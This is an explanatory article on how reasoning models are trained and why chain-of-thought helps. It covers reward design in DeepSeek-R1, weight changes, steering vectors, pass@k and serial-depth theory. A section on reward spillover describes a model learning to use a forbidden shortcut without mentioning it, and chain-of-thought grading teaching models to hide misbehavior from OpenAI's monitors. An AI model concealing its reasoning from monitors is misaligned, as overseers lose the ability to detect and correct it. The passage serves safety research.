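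Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, on 500 competition problems with the R1 template. Even before any of this training, it produced a fair number of self-corrections. In one reply it wrote "Aha!" and then tried a new identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." Nearly all the other base models they examined showed similar behavior.

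Reinforcement learning therefore did not create these phrases. This fits how GRPO works, since it can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally. But Liu and colleagues did find more self-correction in R1-Zero than in the base model. Most likely, the base model already corrected itself sometimes, and training made it do so much more often.

DeepSeek's word counts are weaker evidence that R1-Zero learned to question itself than they seem. If R1-Zero wrote several times as many tokens, it would write "but" and "check" more often even if it was no more inclined to question itself. The jump in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum reply length. A model with more room may reconsider its work more often, or it may use the same phrases over a longer text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent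 signs of reconsideration, but these words can appear without a useful correction. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's replies with self-correction were not necessarily more accurate.

The starting point also affects how large the gains from reinforcement learning appear. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was placed in the R1 template. If training starts from this template, some of the improvement would come from recovering skills that the unfamiliar prompt had suppressed. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, answers questions better with the template than without it.

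### Which parts of a reply each reward covers

R1's rewards covered the thinking and the answer unequally:

| Reward | Depends on the thinking? | Depends on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Yes |
| Format | Only on its tags | No |
| Language consistency | Yes | No |
| Helpfulness | No | Yes |
| Safety | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek added a language reward to the other rewards, equal to the share of words in the thinking that are in the target language. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, the thinking increasingly mixed languages without this reward and stayed in one language with it. Mathematics scores remained about the same, while programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer thinking they can read.

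A small style reward can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, but three are entirely in English and the fourth contains 20% Chinese words. The fourth's reward is only 0.2 lower, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small, so the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. They would get the same advantages if the fourth had given the only wrong answer. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the fourth would get −0.15 for the Chinese words and −0.75 for a wrong answer.

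The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other. DeepSeek kept the better and worse responses about equally long overall so that the model would not simply learn to prefer long answers. The helpfulness model judged only the answer, so R1 was rewarded for useful, clear answers but not for clear thinking. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe.

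This unequal coverage largely explains why thinking and answers read differently. Training pushes an answer toward whatever raters like, such as good organization and a polite tone. It puts little pressure on the style of the thinking that leads to that answer, so the thinking can include repetition, false starts and half-finished sentences.

Example replies also contribute to the difference between the two parts, so rewards can't account for all of it. For some everyday requests, DeepSeek had V3 write the thinking and told it to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and start by considering who the user is and what they need. Human annotators then checked the results.

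*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, found that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote thinking that contained nonsensical phrases and random words, then gave coherent answers. This would be expected if rewards mostly don't depend on how the thinking is worded. Readable examples and a language reward in R1's training didn't fully prevent illegible thinking. Claude's thinking was much more legible, but Anthropic has not published enough about its training to explain why.

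Models also follow instructions about their thinking much less reliably than instructions about their answers. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as to use a certain language, stay under a word limit or write only in capital letters. They ran every question twice, applying the instruction once to the thinking and once to the answer. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in the thinking and 57.3% in the answer.

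R1 followed every instruction about the language of its thinking, perhaps because its training rewarded it for keeping to one language. No model complied when asked to think in capital letters or in JSON. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on examples of thinking that followed instructions, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, which suggests that low compliance is at least partly due to training.

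*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a related test in which open models were asked to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model". The two that complied most often, Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, did so on slightly more than half of 198 science questions. Some of the others, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. These models could evidently write the sentence when asked, but they applied the request to the answer because instructions usually concern that part of the reply.

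### How a reward on the answer can change the thinking

A reward model can influence a language model's thinking even when that thinking is hidden from it. Suppose half of the language model's rollouts contain thinking about a forbidden shortcut. The answers mention the shortcut 80% of the time after such thinking and 10% of the time otherwise. The reward model receives only the answers and gives 0 to those that mention the shortcut and 1 to the rest.

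Rollouts that consider the shortcut in their thinking receive an average reward of 0.2, and the others receive 0.9. Their average advantages are about −0.70 and +0.70. Because GRPO applies the advantage to every token, training makes thoughts about the shortcut less likely, even though the grader had no access to them. The model might stop using the shortcut, or it might keep using it without writing about it. A grader that only checks for mentions would reward both equally.

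A developer could reduce this spillover by giving the thinking and the answer separate advantages, so that a reward for accuracy affects every token but a reward for politeness affects only the answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a version of GSPO that allows a different advantage for each token, though they designed it for multi-turn conversations.

Even then, some influence would remain, because the same weights produce both the thinking and the answer. An update that makes answers more polite changes the layers that also compute the thinking. Training can limit the politeness to text after the closing marker, but a reward that ignores the thinking doesn't correct politeness that spreads there unless it affects the answers.

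Spillover may explain why programming contest results fell when DeepSeek trained too long on the helpfulness reward. The decline could have come from worse thinking or from worse code in the answers, and DeepSeek did not separate the two.

OpenAI has particular reason to care about spillover because it wants to monitor its models' thinking for misbehavior. If a grader rewarded thoughts that look well-behaved, a model could learn to leave out thoughts that reveal misbehavior. OpenAI therefore tries to withhold the thinking from its graders, but it has not always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's account of cases where automated graders had access to the thinking during the training of recent models. OpenAI looked for damage to its ability to monitor the models and reported finding none, and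 the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Withholding the thinking from graders prevents only direct pressure on it.

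## What does reasoning training change inside the network?

Reasoning training changes the values of a network's weights but not its layers or connections. Reinforcement learning barely changes most of the weights. Much of its effect seems to come from making the model use existing abilities more often and at better moments. Researchers still dispute whether it also creates new abilities. Training a model to imitate another model's thinking appears to change the network more deeply.

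### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after training and counted the weights that had kept their value:

| Model or group of models | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
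| A 7B Mistral mathematics model | PPO | 80.8% |
| Several models | Supervised fine-tuning | 6–15% |

All the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero still changed about 94 billion parameters, or 14% of the model's 671 billion.

Some of the weights in the "unchanged" column may have moved a little. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with gaps between neighboring values. Near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006. If training moves a weight by less than half of that, the change can be lost when the software rounds the weight to save it.

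The changes were spread across the network. Nearly every layer and every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalization layers, which rescale the vectors and hardly changed. The change to each matrix also had almost the highest possible rank, meaning that it could alter the vectors in nearly every independent direction. If training had built a compact thinking module, the changes would probably have been clustered in a few layers.

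The team then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight in the resulting models was within 0.0001 of its value in the original run. One of these models scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. The other weights did not need to change, but the network still uses them for every token it generates.

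Reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because the model trains on its own replies. It already gives these replies a fairly high probability, so small adjustments are enough to make the good ones more likely. Text from another source can require changes to almost all the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own correct replies, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same, although this was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Only about 7% stayed the same when models learned from preferences between replies unlike their own. The penalty for drifting from a reference model had much less effect, with 68.8% of weights unchanged without it and 69.8% with it.

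### Training with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small an update could be and still work. They built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much narrower matrices, A and B, which it trains:

W′ = W + AB

For a model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest version trains about 3 million numbers. The new method, TinyLoRA, trains far fewer:

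W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its most important directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, each of which affects a great many weights at once. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's word problems. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They also trained the model on harder competition problems:

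| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters thus achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. The figures in the top and bottom rows come from another group's evaluation. The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in this table but 76% in the other experiment, so the size of the GSM8K gain depends heavily on how one tests the untrained model.

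A 26-byte update is too small to store the methods of school algebra, so the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed for these problems. The update changed how the model used that knowledge. Morris and colleagues theorize that only the model's style had to change, for example toward longer solutions, which are known to help with mathematics.

The experiment doesn't show that training 13 parameters can turn any base model into a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Qwen's original training text may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

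TinyLoRA's update is small in a different sense from R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's training changed billions of weights and could move each one separately, while TinyLoRA alters whole matrices but only in 13 coordinated ways. Both updates are small compared with what the training could have changed, but researchers can't tell from a parameter count what the network now does differently, so they have to look at the vectors inside it.

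### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal vectors while it writes, in order to produce a certain behavior. The weights stay as they are. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, made one for backtracking, which is when a model drops its current approach and tries another. They studied DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that had learned to think by imitating R1, and proceeded as follows:

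1. They had the model write its thinking for 300 prompts, and another language model marked the places where it backtracked.
2. They ran the text through the network again and recorded the vectors at layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack began.
3. They averaged these vectors and subtracted the average over all comparable positions. The difference is the steering vector:

   v = average before backtracking − overall average

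4. While the model wrote new text, they added a multiple of v to its vectors at layer 10 and counted words such as "wait" and "hmm".

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, averaging (3, 1) before backtracking and (1, 1) overall. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0). Adding twice v to a vector of (0, 5) gives (4, 5), which the later layers take as input.

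Adding the vector made the distilled model backtrack much more. The researchers computed a second vector in the same way, but from the base Llama model as it read the same text. This vector worked about as well in the distilled model and pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). The base model therefore already represented something that came before backtracking, although it had never learned to write such thinking.

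Neither vector caused any backtracking in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behavior. The vector didn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, such as doubt, though the researchers did not identify it.

The signal is only part of the mechanism. It appeared throughout much of the model's text, sometimes where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The study covered only one model, so it shows that this kind of reuse can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

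### Steering a base model into reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason by steering them at the right moments. They used nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a thinking model trained from it.

For each thinking model, a sparse autoencoder first sorted the sentences of its thinking into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each vector as a combination of a few recurring patterns.

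They then gave the thinking model's text to the base model and looked for places where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's token. A small additional network set each vector's strength.

Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the text, and the thinking model reads along. When both predict the same token, nothing happens. When they differ, the thinking model's internal vector determines the category, and the software adds that category's steering vector to the base model. The measure of success is how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid makes up:

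gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

Three thinking models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH500:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
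| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for those that had learned from example replies, including QwQ. In the successful pairs, the software steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning the base model already has, whereas imitation adds new ones. Their control experiments suggest that the vectors matter. The hybrid did worse than the base model alone when it used random vectors of the same length, and it recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap when it chose at random among the right vectors.

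The base model in the hybrid still has help, however. The thinking model reads every token and effectively marks each place where it would have continued differently. Knowing when to intervene is valuable in itself, because many of those places may be where the base model is about to make a mistake. The researchers reasonably count this timing as what reinforcement learning taught, but that means the experiment can't show how hard the timing was to learn. They also acknowledge that the poor results for distilled models could reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

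One of their pairs was the same two Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied, and there the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are consistent. The base model contained a signal related to backtracking, but steering could not make it backtrack because only fine-tuning connected that signal to the behavior.

### Why the same training helps some models more

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, its success should depend on the habits a model starts with. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

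In one study, two base models of about the same size were given the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning with PPO. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they contained the habits. Examples with empty or meaningless thinking left it at 30% to 35%. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking, which are useful in Countdown, and reduced the other two.

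In another experiment, the team trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of ordinary mathematical web text, rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama later improved about as much as Qwen if the text contained many examples of the four habits, but improved little if it contained few.

A base model's existing habits are therefore also a result of training. Training Llama on a different set of texts removed the limit on its progress without changing the network's design, so the limit was not fixed by its architecture. The experiments used two small models and one game, and the useful habits may be different for programming or writing.

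### What pass@k measures

A model can become more accurate by solving new problems or by more reliably solving those it could sometimes solve before. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled replies is right. If each reply to a problem has a probability p of being right, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score for a test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p, so researchers sample n replies to each problem, count the number c that are right, and calculate the chance that k replies picked at random from the n would include at least one right one. If one of four replies is right, for example, pass@2 is 50%.

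Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves A in 80% of its attempts and never solves B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 40% |
| pass@64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as successful as the base model with one attempt. But given 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

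Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

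A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one reply had reached the answer by correct reasoning. The results were similar for programming problems, which are even harder to solve by luck because the code has to pass a set of tests.

They also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. For this they used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text of T tokens:

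perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | question, earlier tokens))

The trained model's replies had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most likely replies. This check covered only two problems, but across all of AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions easier to sample but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning, and that it reduces the range of problems a model can solve. Six training methods, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. But a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k. Venhoff and colleagues found a matching difference using steering vectors, a quite different method.

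A small example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When the base model sampled its tokens instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but it also found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

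### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Several researchers think training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training does this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, followed individual problems through training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had been able to solve stopped being solvable. Later in training, the losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

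The study attributes the losses to training too long on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed to solve in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's level. The choice of training problems can therefore determine which side of the dispute an experiment appears to support.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that a model could gain new abilities by improving separately at steps it can already perform, until it can complete sequences that were previously out of reach. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a complete solution is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and even 256 attempts would produce one less than 3% of the time. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each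 step to 90%, the chance of a complete solution rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning something new. The model in this example could already do every step, so one could call the change sharpening, but it almost never produced the complete solution before training and often does afterward. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any solution, as would random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that base models already produced correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which they consider realistic numbers.

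The example also shows a gap in one theoretical argument. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that this kind of training can make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer. That holds when the model practices only one problem, but it doesn't rule out progress on a hard problem through practice on easier ones with the same steps.

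The survey calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) takes the middle position that models may learn to combine skills from their original training, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. The evidence for sharpening is strong for the short training runs and mid-sized open models that Yue and colleagues mostly tested. It is weaker for reinforcement learning in general, because the later studies found exceptions by changing the length of training or the choice of problems.

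### Do parts of the network specialize in thinking?

Training can give parts of a network a special role even if the designers did not plan one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features, which are recurring patterns in a network's vectors, and scored how closely each was tied to reasoning. Most of the important features already existed in the base model and grew stronger. But the scores of 13 features rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive by the end, which the paper interprets as reasoning behavior that reinforcement learning built from scratch.

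Other researchers disagree about how far the changes go. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved models' behavior in arithmetic reasoning by changing the final output probabilities, while leaving their internal representations of errors largely alone. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a broader reorganization. It treats thinking as a sequence of internal states and finds that models with reasoning training, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, have more distinct states and more structured transitions between them than their base models. Both could be right, since a network might represent arithmetic errors as before and still move through a long solution in a new way.

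The same study transferred the trained models' pattern of transitions into base models, which then did better on hard problems. Like the steering experiments, this suggests that a base network can carry out much of the reasoning when something outside it supplies the right sequence.

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers could test whether training has led the router to select certain experts more often during thinking. They could count how often it selects each expert in thinking and in answers on the same subject, then disable the experts it selects more often in thinking. If only the thinking got worse, those experts would have specialized in it. Keeping the subject the same matters because thinking often contains more calculation than answers do, and an expert used more in thinking might specialize in numbers instead.

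Even if the result were clear, such an expert would not be a component designed for thinking, because its role would exist only in the values of the weights. Loading the base model's weights into the same network would remove the specialization but leave every expert in place. The role could also end up in different parts of the network in another training run. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. This overlap is well above the 37% expected by chance but far from complete.

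A signal's learned role can also be imprecise. The backtracking signal in Llama was active in much of the text where no backtracking followed. A designed component would be in the network before training, even if its weights were still random.

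## Why does writing before answering help if the network stays the same?

Writing helps because each token gives the network another run through its layers, and that run can start from the result of an earlier one. This lets the same network carry out a longer chain of calculations. Theorems support this explanation for idealized transformers, and experiments support it for small ones. It very likely applies to large commercial models too, though it is unclear how much of the benefit it accounts for.

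### The limit on one forward pass

Each layer of a transformer works on the vectors that the previous layer produced. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. If each layer counts as one step, a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in a row before it produces a token.

Euclid's algorithm is a calculation of this type. For 1071 and 462, the second division can't start until the first has left a remainder of 147. This example needs three divisions, but large numbers can need dozens, and each division probably takes several layers. If the numbers are large enough, a network that has to answer immediately will run out of layers unless it has learned a shortcut.

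Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a layer is an imprecise unit. They instead count the simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in the longest sequence where each operation needs the one before. By this measure, a forward pass has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they examined and at most 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's figure, because the network processes the extra tokens in parallel.

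Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each vector contains, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer counts as 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 small steps instead of one. A model with 60 layers therefore has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920, and this total is still fixed before the model receives a question.

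### How a written token lengthens the chain

Information in a transformer moves up from layer to layer, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. But attention never carries it back down to a lower layer. Layer 31 can use what layer 30 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 50 computed for them. A result from layer 50 can reach layer 1 only by affecting which token the model outputs. The software then adds that token to the text, and the next forward pass takes it in at the first layer.

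For a network with 60 layers, the longest possible chain is therefore:

- one token: 1 × 60 = 60 steps
- 2,000 thinking tokens: 2,000 × 60 = 120,000 steps

The second figure is a maximum, because the chain is that long only if every token depends on the one before it in a way that matters for the answer. In the Euclid example, the next line uses the remainder 147, but many of the words around such a calculation contribute little or nothing.

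Developers have lengthened the chain of sequential computation mostly by having models write more. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of a single forward pass has grown slowly in open models over recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is right, most of the growth in sequential computation since 2023 has come from longer reasoning, because a model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering has up to 2,000 times as many steps available.

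### A narrow channel

A token can't carry much information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷), which is close to the size of DeepSeek-V4's, conveys at most 17 bits, so a thinking block of 2,000 tokens conveys at most 34,000 bits. A single internal vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Most tokens convey far less than the maximum because they are easy to predict. For example, a token with a probability of 90% conveys only 0.15 bits.

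The network must therefore reduce the outcome of each pass to one token, or spread it over several. This is easy for a remainder such as 147, but harder for a rough estimate that one approach to a proof is more promising than another.

The KV cache holds the internal vectors for earlier tokens. Through attention, later passes can use results that the network worked out at an earlier position but never wrote down. The cache can carry much more than 17 bits, but only from lower layers to higher ones, so it doesn't lengthen the chain.

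The same model can also recompute everything in the cache from the text. Running the same weights over the same tokens produces the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. The only random step is when the software picks a token, and that token then becomes part of the text. This is why DeepSeek can restore an interrupted reply from a log of its tokens.

### Shuffling five books

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E, with a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction lists, for each place on the shelf, the old position of the book that goes there. For example, "2 1 3 4 5" swaps the first two books.

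| Instruction | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | A C D B E |

If the model writes down the current order after each instruction, each step is easy however long the list is, because it needs only the last line and the next instruction. Without writing, it has to work out the combined effect of the whole list within its fixed number of layers. It can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because the same instructions in a different order can give a different result.

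In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to combine lists of permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. One version learned to write the order that resulted from each permutation before it gave the answer.

This version might have done better simply because the written steps gave it more to learn from. The researchers therefore trained another version on the same intermediate results, but only as targets. At each instruction, it had to predict the order so far, and it never got its predictions back as input. For most settings, its accuracy stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The version that wrote its steps solved the task well, even with few layers. (Its score was the chance of predicting every token of a correct chain, which is stricter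 than scoring only the final answer.)

Another test used addition in which only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the result, and a network can add them in parallel. Shallow networks could do this without written steps for lists of moderate length. Written steps therefore helped most where the calculation was hard to do in parallel, as the explanation based on depth predicts.

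### What the theorems prove

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately within a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, provided that the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. Most theorists believe that combining a long list of permutations of five items is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

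Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, if it first writes T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, attention retrieves that gate's two inputs from the text, and the rest of the layer combines them. Writing a value makes the top layer's output available to the bottom layer again, which, in the paper's words, "resets the 'depth'" of the result to 0.

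In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different amounts of writing add:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the book shuffles |
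| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up the most recent token that records a write there, so it never stores the whole tape.

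Very short chains add little because a wide network can check every possible chain at the same time. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 different chains, but 2,000 such tokens can form 2²⁰⁰⁰, which is far too many to check.

Both papers rely on idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. For the results on what writing makes possible, they also assume a simplified form of attention, in which a token can't attend to itself, and a slightly more general normalization step than usual. The limits on transformers that write nothing don't depend on these attention and normalization choices. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, but let the vectors grow slowly with the input length and allow different weights for each length.

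### What they leave open about real models

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal note. The transformer in the proof wastes no tokens, and a real model might never learn to use its tokens that efficiently.

The limits also concern inputs that can grow without end, and they can barely restrict a network at realistic lengths. Two neighboring shuffle instructions can always be merged into one, so a network could reduce 1,000 instructions to 500, then to 250, and finish in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion instructions. The small networks in the experiment failed on much shorter lists, partly because they had few layers and perhaps also because they didn't learn this method in training.

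Another theorem is even further from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof from 2024 that requires no unproven conjectures. It guarantees that a transformer with L layers will fail to apply L functions in a row whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention units) per layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the input length. With 64 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 131,072. Even for a single layer, the guarantee then applies only to inputs of about 10⁸² tokens, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper's suggestion that the same bottleneck causes failures at ordinary lengths is explicitly a hypothesis.

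Results from large models are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Longer thinking helped gpt-oss-120b far more on competition mathematics, where solutions take many steps that build on each other, than on college exams, which depend more on knowledge. Writing in small steps may also help by keeping the model closer to familiar text. For example, 17 × 20 = 340 probably appears more often in training data than 17 × 24 = 408. Familiar text would help even a network with unlimited layers.

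### Tokens as working memory

If written tokens mainly carry results from one pass to the next, they don't have to explain anything to a reader. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build their account of thinking on this point. In computing, a "state" is the information that a process needs in order to continue. They describe generation as repeating a single rule:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

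Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M is the model, including the step that chooses each token, and ⊕ appends the new token to the text.

In one analogy, the model is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and in each interval they can add only one word to the board. They might do a lot of mental arithmetic and write down just the result, and they might also use private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

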